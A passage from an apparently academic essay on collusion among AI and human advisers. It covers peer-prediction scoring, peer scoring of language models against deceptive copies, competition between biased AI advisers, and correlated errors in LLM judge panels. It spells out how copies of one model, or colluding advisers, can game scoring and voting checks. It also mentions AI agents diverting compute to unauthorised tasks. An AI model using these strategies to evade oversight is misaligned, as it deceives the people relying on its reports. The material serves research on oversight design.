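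If a single policy controls both advisers and training rewards it for the sum of their scores, the advisers can collude without a coordinator. Two reports of H earn 14/9 in total, a mixed pair earns 10/9 and two reports of L earn −2, so the policy does best by reporting H twice whatever the signals are. Shared weights would then have the effect of a binding agreement, because neither adviser could deviate on its own.

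The designer can remove the gain from colluding by adding a payment that depends only on the *other* adviser's report. This doesn't change an adviser's incentive to lie alone, since neither controls the other's report. Suppose each adviser receives an extra 4/9 whenever the other reports L. A mixed pair of reports now earns the advisers 14/9 in total, the same as two reports of H. Honest advisers earn 7/9 each, and no pact can raise their combined payment.

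But the advisers also lose nothing by always reporting H. As Jurca and Faltings point out, if all the advisers collude and can share their earnings, they will choose the reports with the highest total payment, true or not. At best, the designer can make true reports pay as much as the most profitable false ones. Any preference for action 1 that she has failed to cancel would then break the tie in favor of false reports.

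*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, 2000), part of the classic work on collusion-proof contracts, studies what a designer can still achieve when agents can pay one another and sign a side contract about what to report, but also have secrets from one another. Without collusion, even a weak correlation between the agents' information lets the designer do as well as if she knew everything, provided that payments can be large enough. (This is a result by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, and Proposition 7 is similar.) With collusion, she generally has to accept a less efficient decision, and her gain from the correlation shrinks gradually to nothing as the correlation weakens.

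### What it costs to resist colluders

Jurca and Faltings search for the lowest payments that make honesty more profitable than lying by a fixed margin, and then add conditions that rule out particular kinds of collusion. If advisers care about the decision, the margin must exceed what they could gain by distorting it, and the payments grow in proportion to the margin. The amounts below are for a margin of $1.

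The first idea is to pay clients nothing when their reviews all agree. With four reviews, the site can pay for a positive review if exactly two of the other three are positive, and for a negative review if exactly two of the other three are negative. It also pays a tiny amount to a client who disagrees with all three others. This requires at least four reviews, because with fewer the site can't reward near-agreement without also rewarding unanimity.

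In the plumber example, these conditions lead to payments of about $6.29 for a positive review and $12.36 for a negative one. An honest client earns about $1.82 on average, compared with $1.15 under the cheapest four-review scheme that ignores collusion. In return for the extra cost, honesty becomes the only equilibrium in which all clients follow the same simple plan.

Colluders can still get around it by taking different roles. Suppose three clients always write negative reviews and the fourth always writes a positive one. The three earn $12.36 each. The fourth earns almost nothing but would earn less by joining them, so this is an equilibrium. If the clients take turns writing the positive review, each earns over $9 on average.

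Jurca and Faltings fix this by moving the tiny payment from the lone dissenter to unanimous clients. The fourth client now prefers to agree with the others, which leaves nobody earning more than the tiny amount. With four clients, the only remaining equilibria are honest reporting and the two in which everyone tells the same lie, and honesty pays far more. However, someone who owned all four accounts would keep the fourth one dissenting and collect $37.

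If clients can discuss their reviews after seeing the plumber's work, no scheme that pays them by comparing reviews can make honesty strictly better than lying. A client who knows what the others will write also knows which review pays more, and that review pays more whether or not the plumber did a good job. Peer scoring therefore works only while advisers are uncertain about each other's reports.

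The designer can do more if she knows that some advisers are honest and outside the coalition. In the plumber example with four clients, two of whom may collude, some payments make honesty the best choice for each colluder whatever the other one writes. They cost about $1.25 per honest client, only 10 cents more than the scheme with no protection.

To see how this changes with the size of the coalition, Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems and solved them for groups of 5 to 25 clients. Protection costs almost nothing while colluders make up less than a third of the group, but beyond that its cost rises exponentially. If more than half collude, no payments can make honesty a colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders do, because they can always choose reports that offset the honest reports.

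They find a different limit when a single owner controls many accounts and wants the highest total payment. The designer can make honesty the owner's best choice even if the owner controls all but one of the accounts. This is consistent with the limit of one half because the owner chooses all its reports together, so honesty only has to earn more than the owner's other combined plans. The owner's reports are in effect a forecast of the one independent review, and the designer can set the payments so that their total rewards an accurate forecast. The cost again rises exponentially, this time once the owner has more than half the accounts.

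A single independent adviser can therefore be very valuable. But the designer has to be sure that this adviser is honest and know the probabilities used to calculate the payments. The results also cover only yes-or-no observations and colluders who don't randomise.

### Paying for disagreement

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) drops the assumption that the designer knows these probabilities. In its *Disagreement Mechanism*, each adviser gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The payments have three parts.

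1. The designer splits the advisers into two groups. Within a group, an adviser earns more if its forecast fits a randomly chosen colleague's answer, and loses money if that colleague gave the same answer but a different forecast.
2. The designer deducts each group's earnings from the other group's, so that the total from the first two parts is always zero.
3. Each adviser also receives a bonus that depends on two *other* advisers chosen at random. The bonus is positive if their answers differ and so do their forecasts, and negative if they gave the same answer but different forecasts.

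An adviser can affect only the first part of its own pay, so the second and third parts don't change its incentives. But the bonuses determine how much the advisers earn as a group. Suppose they all agree to answer "good". To protect the first part of their pay, they all forecast that everyone will say "good", so their forecasts are identical and the bonuses fall to zero.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, under some conditions on the advisers' shared beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and pays at least as much as any other equilibrium in which all advisers use the same strategy. The only ones that pay as much are those in which the advisers swap the labels, for instance by saying "bad" whenever they mean "good". If advisers use different strategies, an equilibrium can pay somewhat more than honesty, but the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the number of advisers grows.

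No mechanism designed without knowledge of the probabilities can always pay advisers more for honest reports than for reports with the labels "good" and "bad" swapped. Advisers who swap the labels in one world send the same reports as honest advisers in a second world where good and bad have changed places, so they must earn the same. If honesty always paid more than swapping, honest advisers would have to earn more in the first world than in the second and, by the same argument, more in the second than in the first, which is impossible.

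All this helps only against equilibria, which are pacts that nobody wants to break. Someone who owned all the accounts could tell half of them to answer "good" and forecast that everyone will say "good", and the other half to do the same with "bad". The forecasts would be very inaccurate, but the losses from them would cancel between the two groups, and every pair that disagreed would bring the largest possible bonus.

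If the designer can ask many similar questions, she does not need the forecasts. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), the same two researchers pay each adviser according to how much its answers reveal about a colleague's answers across all the questions. An adviser that always says "good" earns nothing because its answers reveal nothing about the colleague's. With enough questions, honesty is each adviser's best choice whatever the others do, and an honest adviser that switches to lying cannot raise any adviser's expected pay.

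The theorem's protection against coalitions assumes that each answer depends only on the adviser's private signal. Two advisers who see the same list of questions could break this assumption by agreeing to say "good" to every odd-numbered question and "bad" to the rest. Their answers would then predict each other perfectly, while honest answers based on noisy evidence would not.

### Language models scored by a weaker model

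Peer scoring has also reached language models, where the answers are often whole pages of reasoning. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question and use a separate model, the "expert", to compare the answers. The expert estimates how likely a second model's answer is, first without seeing the first model's answer and then after seeing it. The first model's score is

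log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer).

A model earns points when its answer helps the expert predict another model's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, because it only has to predict their answers, not judge them.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. If their prior beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough models and experts.

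The claim that no other equilibrium gives the advisers a higher score assumes that the expert knows what strategies the models are using. In the earlier example with signals H and L, if the expert takes every report at face value, honest advisers earn 0.085 each on average under this logarithmic score. If one adviser always reports L and the other always reports H, each earns log(4/3), or about 0.288, and neither can gain by switching. An expert that knew their strategies could predict both reports with certainty, and the score would be zero. In the experiments, the expert sees three earlier questions with the models' answers before it makes its prediction, which gives it some chance to learn the models' strategies.

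The main training experiment used about 37,000 questions from 85 subject areas. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. The expert had 135 million parameters, and the training never used the correct answers. The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost, but it regained less when a model with 7 billion parameters graded the answers directly.

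A weak expert can even be an advantage. Graders that marked answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still distinguished honest models from deceptive ones when the size difference was over a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the first model's answer, whereas a strong expert can often work out the answer by itself, so a misleading answer does more damage to the weak expert's prediction and earns a lower score.

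Peer scores do not always track accuracy. Their correlation with whether an answer was correct was 0.19 with an expert of 500 million parameters and −0.16 with an expert of 7 billion, while direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter model achieved 0.24. Results also varied by subject. The correlation across topics between peer scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap between expert and adviser could be much larger today.

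Qiu and colleagues had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions and told one, two or three of them to give false but convincing answers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. The plumber's reviews carry the same danger, because a report earns more when more reports agree with it.

The results were better with an expert of 360 million parameters. Overall, a copy would have lowered its own score by switching from honesty to deception, even when most of the others were deceptive. Honest copies also scored higher than deceptive ones when compared directly, though the results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

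This is encouraging, but it tests models lying separately more than models colluding. The deceptive copies had no chance to agree on a story, and nobody trained them to raise their combined score. The theorems likewise cover only models that deceive alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave guarantees against collusion to future research. Training two models on the sum of their peer scores would test collusion more directly, by showing whether they learn something like the agreement to always report H.

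## Competition between differently biased AI advisers

Mediation and peer scoring both involve comparing what several advisers say about the same case. A decision-maker can instead compare the advisers' records, choose the most useful adviser and listen only to it. An adviser that wants to influence her then has to offer better advice than its rivals. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when this competition gives her advice as good as a perfectly aligned adviser's, even though every available adviser is biased.

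### Choosing one adviser

The advisers in this model are companies that each deploy an AI model. The game has four steps.

1. Each company commits to a *conversation rule*, which determines its model's next message from what the model knows and the conversation so far.
2. The decision-maker sees all the rules, works out how well she would do on average with each, and picks the best one.
3. Chance draws the state. She talks to the model she picked and then acts.
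4. Every company receives a payoff that depends on the state and her action, whether or not she picked its model.

Under cheap talk, an adviser chooses its words after seeing the state, so the decision-maker cannot rely on its promises. In this model, each company fixes its reporting rule beforehand, as in Bayesian persuasion. Collina and colleagues argue that this suits language models, because a company trains the weights at great expense and then leaves them unchanged while users learn how the model behaves. They expect cheap talk to become more relevant as AI agents start to carry memory between sessions.

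Commitment alone doesn't make advisers honest. The seller who could commit praised every good product and one bad product in three, so the customer gained nothing. A second seller with the same wishes would not help her. Either seller could attract her with a more honest rule, but that would reduce sales, and in this model both sellers benefit from a sale whichever of them advised it.

### Weighted alignment

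Competition can help when the advisers' biases differ enough to cancel out. Let u_i(ω, a) be adviser i's payoff and v(ω, a) the decision-maker's, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The advisers satisfy *weighted alignment* with error ε if there are weights w_i ≥ 0 and a constant c such that

|Σ w_i u_i(ω, a) + c − v(ω, a)| ≤ ε

for every state ω and every action a. (The 2026 version of the paper calls this condition market alignment.) No single adviser has to be close to her, and she doesn't need to know the weights.

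Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models built by drug companies. Each model favors better treatments but also favors its own company's drug. Suppose there are four companies, and each one's payoff is the patient's benefit plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its drug. If every possible treatment belongs to one of the four, their average payoff is the patient's benefit plus 0.05, whatever the doctor prescribes. Weighted alignment then holds exactly, with weights of 1/4 and c = −0.05.

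Now suppose that some patients need no drug. No company profits when the doctor prescribes nothing, so the average payoff includes the extra 0.05 only when the doctor prescribes a drug. The best constant is halfway between the values that fit these two cases, which leaves an error of ε = 0.025.

How much the companies care about patients also matters. If each gave the patient's benefit a tenth as much weight, the doctor's payoff would still be an exact weighted sum as long as every treatment had a maker, because the weights in that sum could be ten times larger. But larger weights magnify any gap, so the error with the "no drug" option would rise from 0.025 to 0.25. If the companies cared only about sales, their payoffs would carry no information about what is good for patients, and the condition would fail.

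### Why she loses at most 2ε

Let V* be the decision-maker's average payoff from the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would offer. According to Theorem 6 of Collina and colleagues, she gets at least V* − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium of the selection game.

To prove it, suppose she gets less than that in some equilibrium, and call her payoff V. Any adviser could switch to offering R*. She would then pick that adviser, since R* gives her more than anything else on offer, and the result would be the same whichever adviser had switched. In an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so each adviser's average payoff under R*, written U_i*, is no higher than its equilibrium payoff U_i. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

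Σ w_i U_i* ≤ Σ w_i U_i.

By weighted alignment, the left side is at least V* − c − ε and the right side is at most V − c + ε. Therefore V ≥ V* − 2ε, which contradicts the assumption. The weights must be nonnegative because a negative weight would reverse one of the inequalities.

A courtroom example from the same paper illustrates the argument. A judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge if the defendant is convicted and nothing otherwise. The defence lawyer gets the same payoff as the judge if the defendant is acquitted and nothing otherwise, so the judge's payoff is always the sum of the other two.

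| Verdicts | Prosecutor | Defence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always convict | 5/3 | 0 | 5/3 |
| Acquit the innocent and half of the guilty | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Always correct | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

Under cheap talk these two advisers would be useless to the judge, because they want opposite verdicts in both states. With commitment, the prosecutor would choose the first row if it were the judge's only adviser, and the defence would choose the second row if it were. Neither rule can last when they compete, because each adviser would gain by offering full honesty if the judge were following the other's rule. Whenever the judge gets less than 2, at least one adviser gets less than it would from correct verdicts.

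This depends on the advisers responding to each other. If each commits to the rule that would be best for it as the only adviser, the judge still gets only 5/3, even if she combines what both tell her.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that any adviser could offer R*, so they must all have the same information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows what can happen when their information differs. Two drug firms each choose whether to reveal how well their own drug works for each consumer. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of being highly effective for a given person. Half the consumers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective.

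Each firm sells to 25 percent of consumers if neither reveals anything, and to 34 percent if both reveal. But a firm that reveals alone sells to only 20 percent, because most of the consumers who always buy learn that its drug isn't right for them and choose the other. Both firms therefore stay silent, although they would reveal everything if they colluded. In a keynote published by the US Federal Trade Commission, Kamenica notes that blocking a merger in such a market leaves consumers with less information.

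Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that, whatever the advisers want, competition never reveals less than collusion if each adviser can always bring about by itself any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. If each drug firm could also test its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the selection game, allows advisers to know different things, but its guarantee covers only the information they have in common, and the two drug firms have none.

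The decision-maker can do better if she is the one who commits. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies advisers who each see a different part of the state. It shows that the decision-maker can maximise her payoff and make full honesty an equilibrium by announcing a policy for choosing actions.

Theorem 6 also assumes that she picks one adviser. If she talks to all of them, the effect of one adviser switching to R* may depend on what the others say. Collina and colleagues still prove the 2ε bound if a single aligned adviser could teach her which action is best. Otherwise they need further assumptions about her evidence and behaviour.

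Companies may find it hard to reach an equilibrium. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) study advisers who commit to rules and all speak to the decision-maker. They prove that finding one adviser's best rule is NP-hard even with two advisers, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general, although it is sometimes easy to construct one in which the decision-maker learns the best action.

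She must also judge the rules correctly. If she picks the model that sounds most convincing, companies will compete to make their models sound convincing. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimising language models for market success made them misaligned.

Uncertainty about rivals can replace weighted alignment. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), the decision-maker also picks one adviser, and competition can force the advisers to reveal everything if each thinks its rivals might share the decision-maker's preferences. A very small probability of this is enough.

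### Does the condition hold for language models?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted sum of biased models comes closer to a person's preferences than the best single model does. Their first test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1-mini scored each scenario from 0 to 100 under a prompt telling it to judge like an everyday person, and these scores stood in for the decision-maker's preferences. The researchers created the advisers by having GPT-4.1 rephrase the prompt in 100 ways and GPT-4.1-mini score the scenarios again under each version. The second test compared film ratings produced under 100 prompt variants with average human ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

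| Reduction in mean squared error against the best single variant | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | about 52% | about 75% |
| Non-negative weights that sum to 1 | about 52% | about 71% |

These improvements are larger in squared error than on the scale of ε. A 52 percent cut in squared error reduces the typical error by about 31 percent, and a 75 percent cut reduces it by half.

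A simple average did badly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single variant. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only requires that suitable weights exist, but it does count against one reason for expecting them to exist. Collina and colleagues show that if each model's payoffs equal the decision-maker's plus independent errors that average zero, averaging enough models' payoffs gives a result close to hers. With two actions and four states, as on the grant panel, their formula requires 289 models to make ε at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Averaging 100 variants should have removed most of the error if their errors had been independent in this way, so the variants evidently had errors in common.

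This is to be expected of prompt variants, which differ in their instructions but not in their training. The experiments show that rewording an instruction can produce errors that partly offset one another, but not how far the errors of separately trained models would do so. In the ETHICS test, the same model also supplied the target, so any mistake it makes about everyday morality under every prompt would appear in both the target and the variants and would not count as an error. Repeating both tests with more varied characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films, gave similar results, but these characters were still prompts.

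A third test, closer to a real market, used nine language models and individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The best non-negative combination of models was consistently closer to people's answers than the best single model, and the error generally fell as more models became available. In the follow-up paper, Collina and colleagues ran a similar test on demographic groups and found that some were harder to match than others. Among political groups, "very conservative" respondents were the hardest to match.

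All these figures are average errors, while the theorem uses the largest error over all states and actions. According to the follow-up, a small average error is necessary for a small ε but doesn't guarantee it. Whether the condition holds in practice will depend heavily on how similar deployed models are.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition itself in small games with up to six advisers. The decision-maker's payoff never fell below the theorem's guarantee and usually exceeded it, though in some games it matched the guarantee exactly. In most cases, adding a second adviser improved her payoff significantly.

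### When the advisers agree on worse rules

Theorem 6 covers advisers who switch rules one at a time, but the same inequality limits what groups can do. Suppose every adviser offers R*, and a coalition then agrees to offer something else.

If even one adviser outside the coalition still offers R*, the decision-maker can choose it and get V*, the most that any rule could give her. This holds whatever the coalition's members want and however they pay one another. The majority rule required more than half the advisers to be honest, because she cannot tell which of several conflicting reports is true. Here one adviser is enough, because she can see which rule is best before she chooses. If she listens to everyone instead, one fully informative adviser can still protect her. As Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) point out in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, an adviser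 can add to the information that the others reveal but cannot remove any of it.

If all the advisers switch, R* is no longer available. Let V′ be her new payoff and U_i′ the advisers' new payoffs, and suppose that no adviser with a positive weight loses from the pact. Then

Σ w_i U_i′ ≥ Σ w_i U_i*.

The left side is at most V′ − c + ε and the right side is at least V* − c − ε, so V′ ≥ V* − 2ε. A pact that benefits all the advisers therefore lowers her payoff by at most 2ε. If ε is 0, no such pact can exist, because a gain for all of them would require her to get more than V*. The payoffs are averages over all states, so the argument also covers advisers who agree to trade favours between states before they know which one holds.

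In the example of the four drug companies, a pact can cause a loss of almost the full 2ε. Suppose that prescribing a drug to patients who need none lowers the benefit by 0.03. If all four models agree to recommend a drug to these patients and share them equally, each company gains 0.05 in average sales and loses 0.03 in patient benefit, so all four are better off. The pact would still benefit them if the harm were anything below 0.05, which equals 2ε.

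When weighted alignment fails badly, a pact can remove all the value of the advice. One of the simulated games has five advisers and three states. In each state a different action is best for the decision-maker, and a compromise action is fairly good in all three. The table gives average payoffs if the states are equally likely.

| What she does | Her payoff | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Adviser 3 | Advisers 4 and 5 |
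|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise in every state | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Best action in state 1, compromise otherwise | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best action in states 1 and 2, compromise in state 3 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Best action in every state | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Without advice, she would always compromise. If the advisers compete, adviser 1 gains by revealing when the state is 1, adviser 2 then gains by also revealing when it is 2, and adviser 3 gains by revealing everything. She gets her best outcome, but all five advisers end up worse off than if they had all stayed silent. A binding agreement to stay silent would therefore benefit every adviser and hurt her. A sum of five gains with non-negative weights cannot be a loss, so weighted alignment cannot hold here with a small error.

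Harm that doesn't affect the advisers' payoffs also breaks the condition. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing power from their owners' work to an unauthorised task. Market prices discourage this, but less so when diversion raises the risk of a loss that people share, because such a loss reduces the return to honest work more than it reduces the agents' reward from diversion.

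### Payments and mergers

A pact that hurts some advisers can still go ahead if the winners compensate them. Whether the pact is worthwhile then depends on the advisers' total payoff. If weighted alignment holds with equal weights, as it does for the four drug companies, this total rises and falls with the decision-maker's payoff, apart from the error. In that case, payments don't let the advisers harm her more than they could without payments.

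With unequal weights, the companies can profit by colluding at the patient's expense. Suppose there are only two drugs, and a prescription is worth 0.1 to the first drug's maker and 0.5 to the second's, on top of the patient's benefit. Weighted alignment holds exactly with weights of 5/6 and 1/6, so companies that compete will serve the doctor perfectly. But suppose the first drug is better for a patient by 0.15, and both companies' models recommend the second. The second company gains 0.35 and the first loses 0.25. If the second pays the first 0.3, each company ends up 0.05 ahead, while the patient loses 0.15. A firm that owned both companies would have both models recommend the second drug without needing any payment between them.

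The payment has to be part of a binding contract. By Theorem 6, rules that leave the doctor more than 2ε short of V* are not an equilibrium, so at least one company would gain by going back to R*. Here the first company would gain, because it could take the money and then offer honest advice. The one-round game leaves out repeated model releases, which would make such a pact easier to sustain because companies could punish a defector later.

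A merger that leaves one company independent is less dangerous, because that company could still protect the doctor by offering R*. But the merger replaces two payoffs with their sum, and suitable weights may not exist for the new set of companies. If they don't, everyone offering R* can still be an equilibrium, but the theorem no longer rules out worse equilibria.

A pact may be hard to detect from the rules the companies offer. Collina and colleagues observe that in any equilibrium of the selection game, the unchosen companies could copy the chosen one's rule without changing the result. Identical rules are therefore consistent with both competition and collusion.

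### Several users

When the advisers serve several users, they can also trade one user's interests against another's. The follow-up by Collina and colleagues contains an example with two users and two advisers, which works with these numbers. There are ten equally likely states. A user gets 1 for naming the true state, 0.2 for opting out and nothing for a wrong guess, so an uninformed user opts out. Adviser 1 gets 1 if user 1 names the true state and 2 if user 2 opts out. Adviser 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped.

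If each adviser must offer the same rule to everyone, silence is an equilibrium, because an adviser who revealed the state would gain 1 from the user it wants to inform and lose 2 from the other. Both users get 0.2 in that equilibrium instead of 1. If the advisers can offer each user a separate rule, silence is no longer an equilibrium, because each adviser gains by privately informing the user it wants to inform. Both users then learn the state.

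This is one case of a general result. Suppose each adviser's payoff is a sum of parts that each concern one user, and each user's own payoff is approximately a non-negative combination of the parts that concern that user. Then, with separate rules, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with an aligned adviser. Only some of the advisers need to satisfy this condition.

The guarantee does not cover pacts between advisers. In the example, the condition holds exactly, but each adviser gets 1 when both users are informed and would get 2 if both advisers agreed to stay silent. The earlier argument about groups fails because an adviser can accept a loss on one user in return for a larger gain on the other. The seller and the rival made the same kind of trade between good and bad products, and it requires neither payments nor common ownership.

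Advisers gain nothing from collusion under a stronger condition, which requires each adviser's payoff to be a non-negative combination of the users' payoffs. If the advisers also have the same information and can reveal all of it, full disclosure is best for every user and therefore for every adviser, so no pact can improve on it, even one that includes payments. In their survey data, Collina and colleagues found this condition harder to meet than the weaker one. The fitting errors were 30 to 40 percent larger, and many single models gave almost no weight to at least one group of users, although adding one or two more models helped a great deal.

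## How AI advisers differ from human experts

The rules so far take the list of advisers and their interests as given. This is usually reasonable with human experts, since five people count as five separate advisers and a seller clearly wants a sale. Both are harder to establish for a panel of language models, because several members may be copies of one model and even its developer may not know its interests. However, the designer has far more control over models than she would over people, since she decides what information each model receives and retains, and may also control how it is rewarded in training.

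### Three copies on a panel of five

Suppose the grant director replaces her five reviewers with AI systems. Reviewers 1 to 3, the lenient ones, are copies of one model with the same instructions. Reviewers 4 and 5, the strict ones, are different models from different companies. She expects at most two reviewers to collude, so she uses the majority rule.

When the state is DB, all three copies prefer approval. They run the same weights on the same file, so if one of them reports DG, the others probably will too. Three reports of DG then outnumber two of DB, and the director funds a grant she wants to reject. Her payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.5, the same as if she had let the lenient model decide.

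The copies don't need to exchange messages or even know about one another. A lone liar loses nothing under the majority rule, so the rule does not discourage a model from slanting its reports. One adviser that does this is harmless on a panel of five, but three copies of it decide the result.

Now suppose she gives the three copies a single vote between them. The panel then has three votes, the two strict reviewers outvote the lenient model in DB, and she gets 0.75 again. But the strict reviewers now hold a majority. If they can collude, they can name DB whenever the state is DG and block grants she would like to fund.

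| How she counts the panel | Only the copies act together | Only the strict reviewers act together | Both groups do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five advisers | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Three advisers | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To choose between the two counts, she has to know which reviewers can act together, not just how many.

Using copies of one model as advisers also removes much of the protection that k-resilience gets from mixed interests. In a group of three human reviewers, there is often one who would lose from the lie and refuses to join. Copies with the same instructions have the same preferred action in every state, so a lie benefits all of them or none. A single bug in the shared model also makes three advisers faulty at once, one more than the majority rule can withstand.

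### Models that make the same mistakes

Copies can mislead the director even if they don't care what she decides. In the earlier example, she needs four reports of B to reject a grant, and each reviewer errs 2 percent of the time. She lets through about 0.4 percent of bad grants if the reviewers err independently, and about 2 percent if the three copies always err together.

Models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models with the same developer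 or the same architecture agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures.

A majority vote fails mainly when advisers agree on the same wrong answer, because scattered errors would rarely give any false answer a majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

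A formula from survey statistics expresses this as an effective number of advisers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and n_eff equals n. If all the models always err together, ρ is 1 and n_eff is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. If the models had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94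 percent of the time. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 percent of cases.

Changing the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the answers barely changed these results. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping, found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. A second prompt for the same model therefore adds less independent information than a model from another family.

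Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) repeated the exercise in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* with newer models, which had to choose the better of two responses. One panel had five small open-weight models, each with two prompts. Another had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from competing companies.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
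| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were each right about 92 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time, but it was right only 93 percent of the time.

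Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models will all "fail" an item whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 3 percent of the official answers were wrong and each model independently misjudged 5 percent of the items. The measured correlation would be about 0.33, even though the models shared no weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among the small models, but those models make many more mistakes of their own. The figure of 0.56 is therefore probably too high an estimate of how strongly the leading models' own mistakes are correlated.

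A leading model and a small one had an error correlation of only 0.07. Adding the five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three best models alone reached 93.3 percent. It can thus be worth consulting a weaker adviser for its independence, though not necessarily giving it an equal vote.

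Human panels appear to be more independent than AI panels. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. However, Kohli drew the labels at random from everyone's pooled answers, so the estimate cannot detect people who share a particular blind spot. Kohli also treated the majority answer from these same people as correct, and both choices favour the humans.

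### Shared errors and joint lies

The models in these tests had no stake in the answers, so their shared errors are not evidence of collusion. A panel with almost independent errors could still collude, for instance if all its members had learned to promote the same product, while nine models with highly correlated errors might all be honest. The effective number therefore cannot replace n in the condition k < n/2. Hossain and colleagues add that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

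Lying and sincere error also need different remedies. The mediator deters lying by responding to conflicting reports in a way that leaves a liar no better off, but this has no effect on an adviser that believes its false report. Better evidence helps that adviser, but a dishonest one may only use it to judge more precisely when to lie.

A designer can distinguish an AI adviser's honest mistakes from strategic reports by running the same case twice with the same evidence, telling the model in one run that it works for the applicant and in the other that it works for a rival. An honest mistake should appear in both runs, whereas a strategic report should favor whichever party the model was told it works for. This test is harder to run on a human expert, who would remember the first interview. It also misses interests that the model acquired in training and keeps under any instructions.

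A group that misleads the panel on selected cases can make the panel look more independent, so a low measured correlation does not prove safety. Hossain and colleagues took 2,000 pairs of responses and reversed the official answer on up to a fifth of them. They chose pairs in which judges with a strong position bias (a tendency to favour whichever response appears in a certain place) already backed the response that now counted as wrong. The majority was wrong on nearly all the reversed pairs, yet the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

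### What an AI adviser wants

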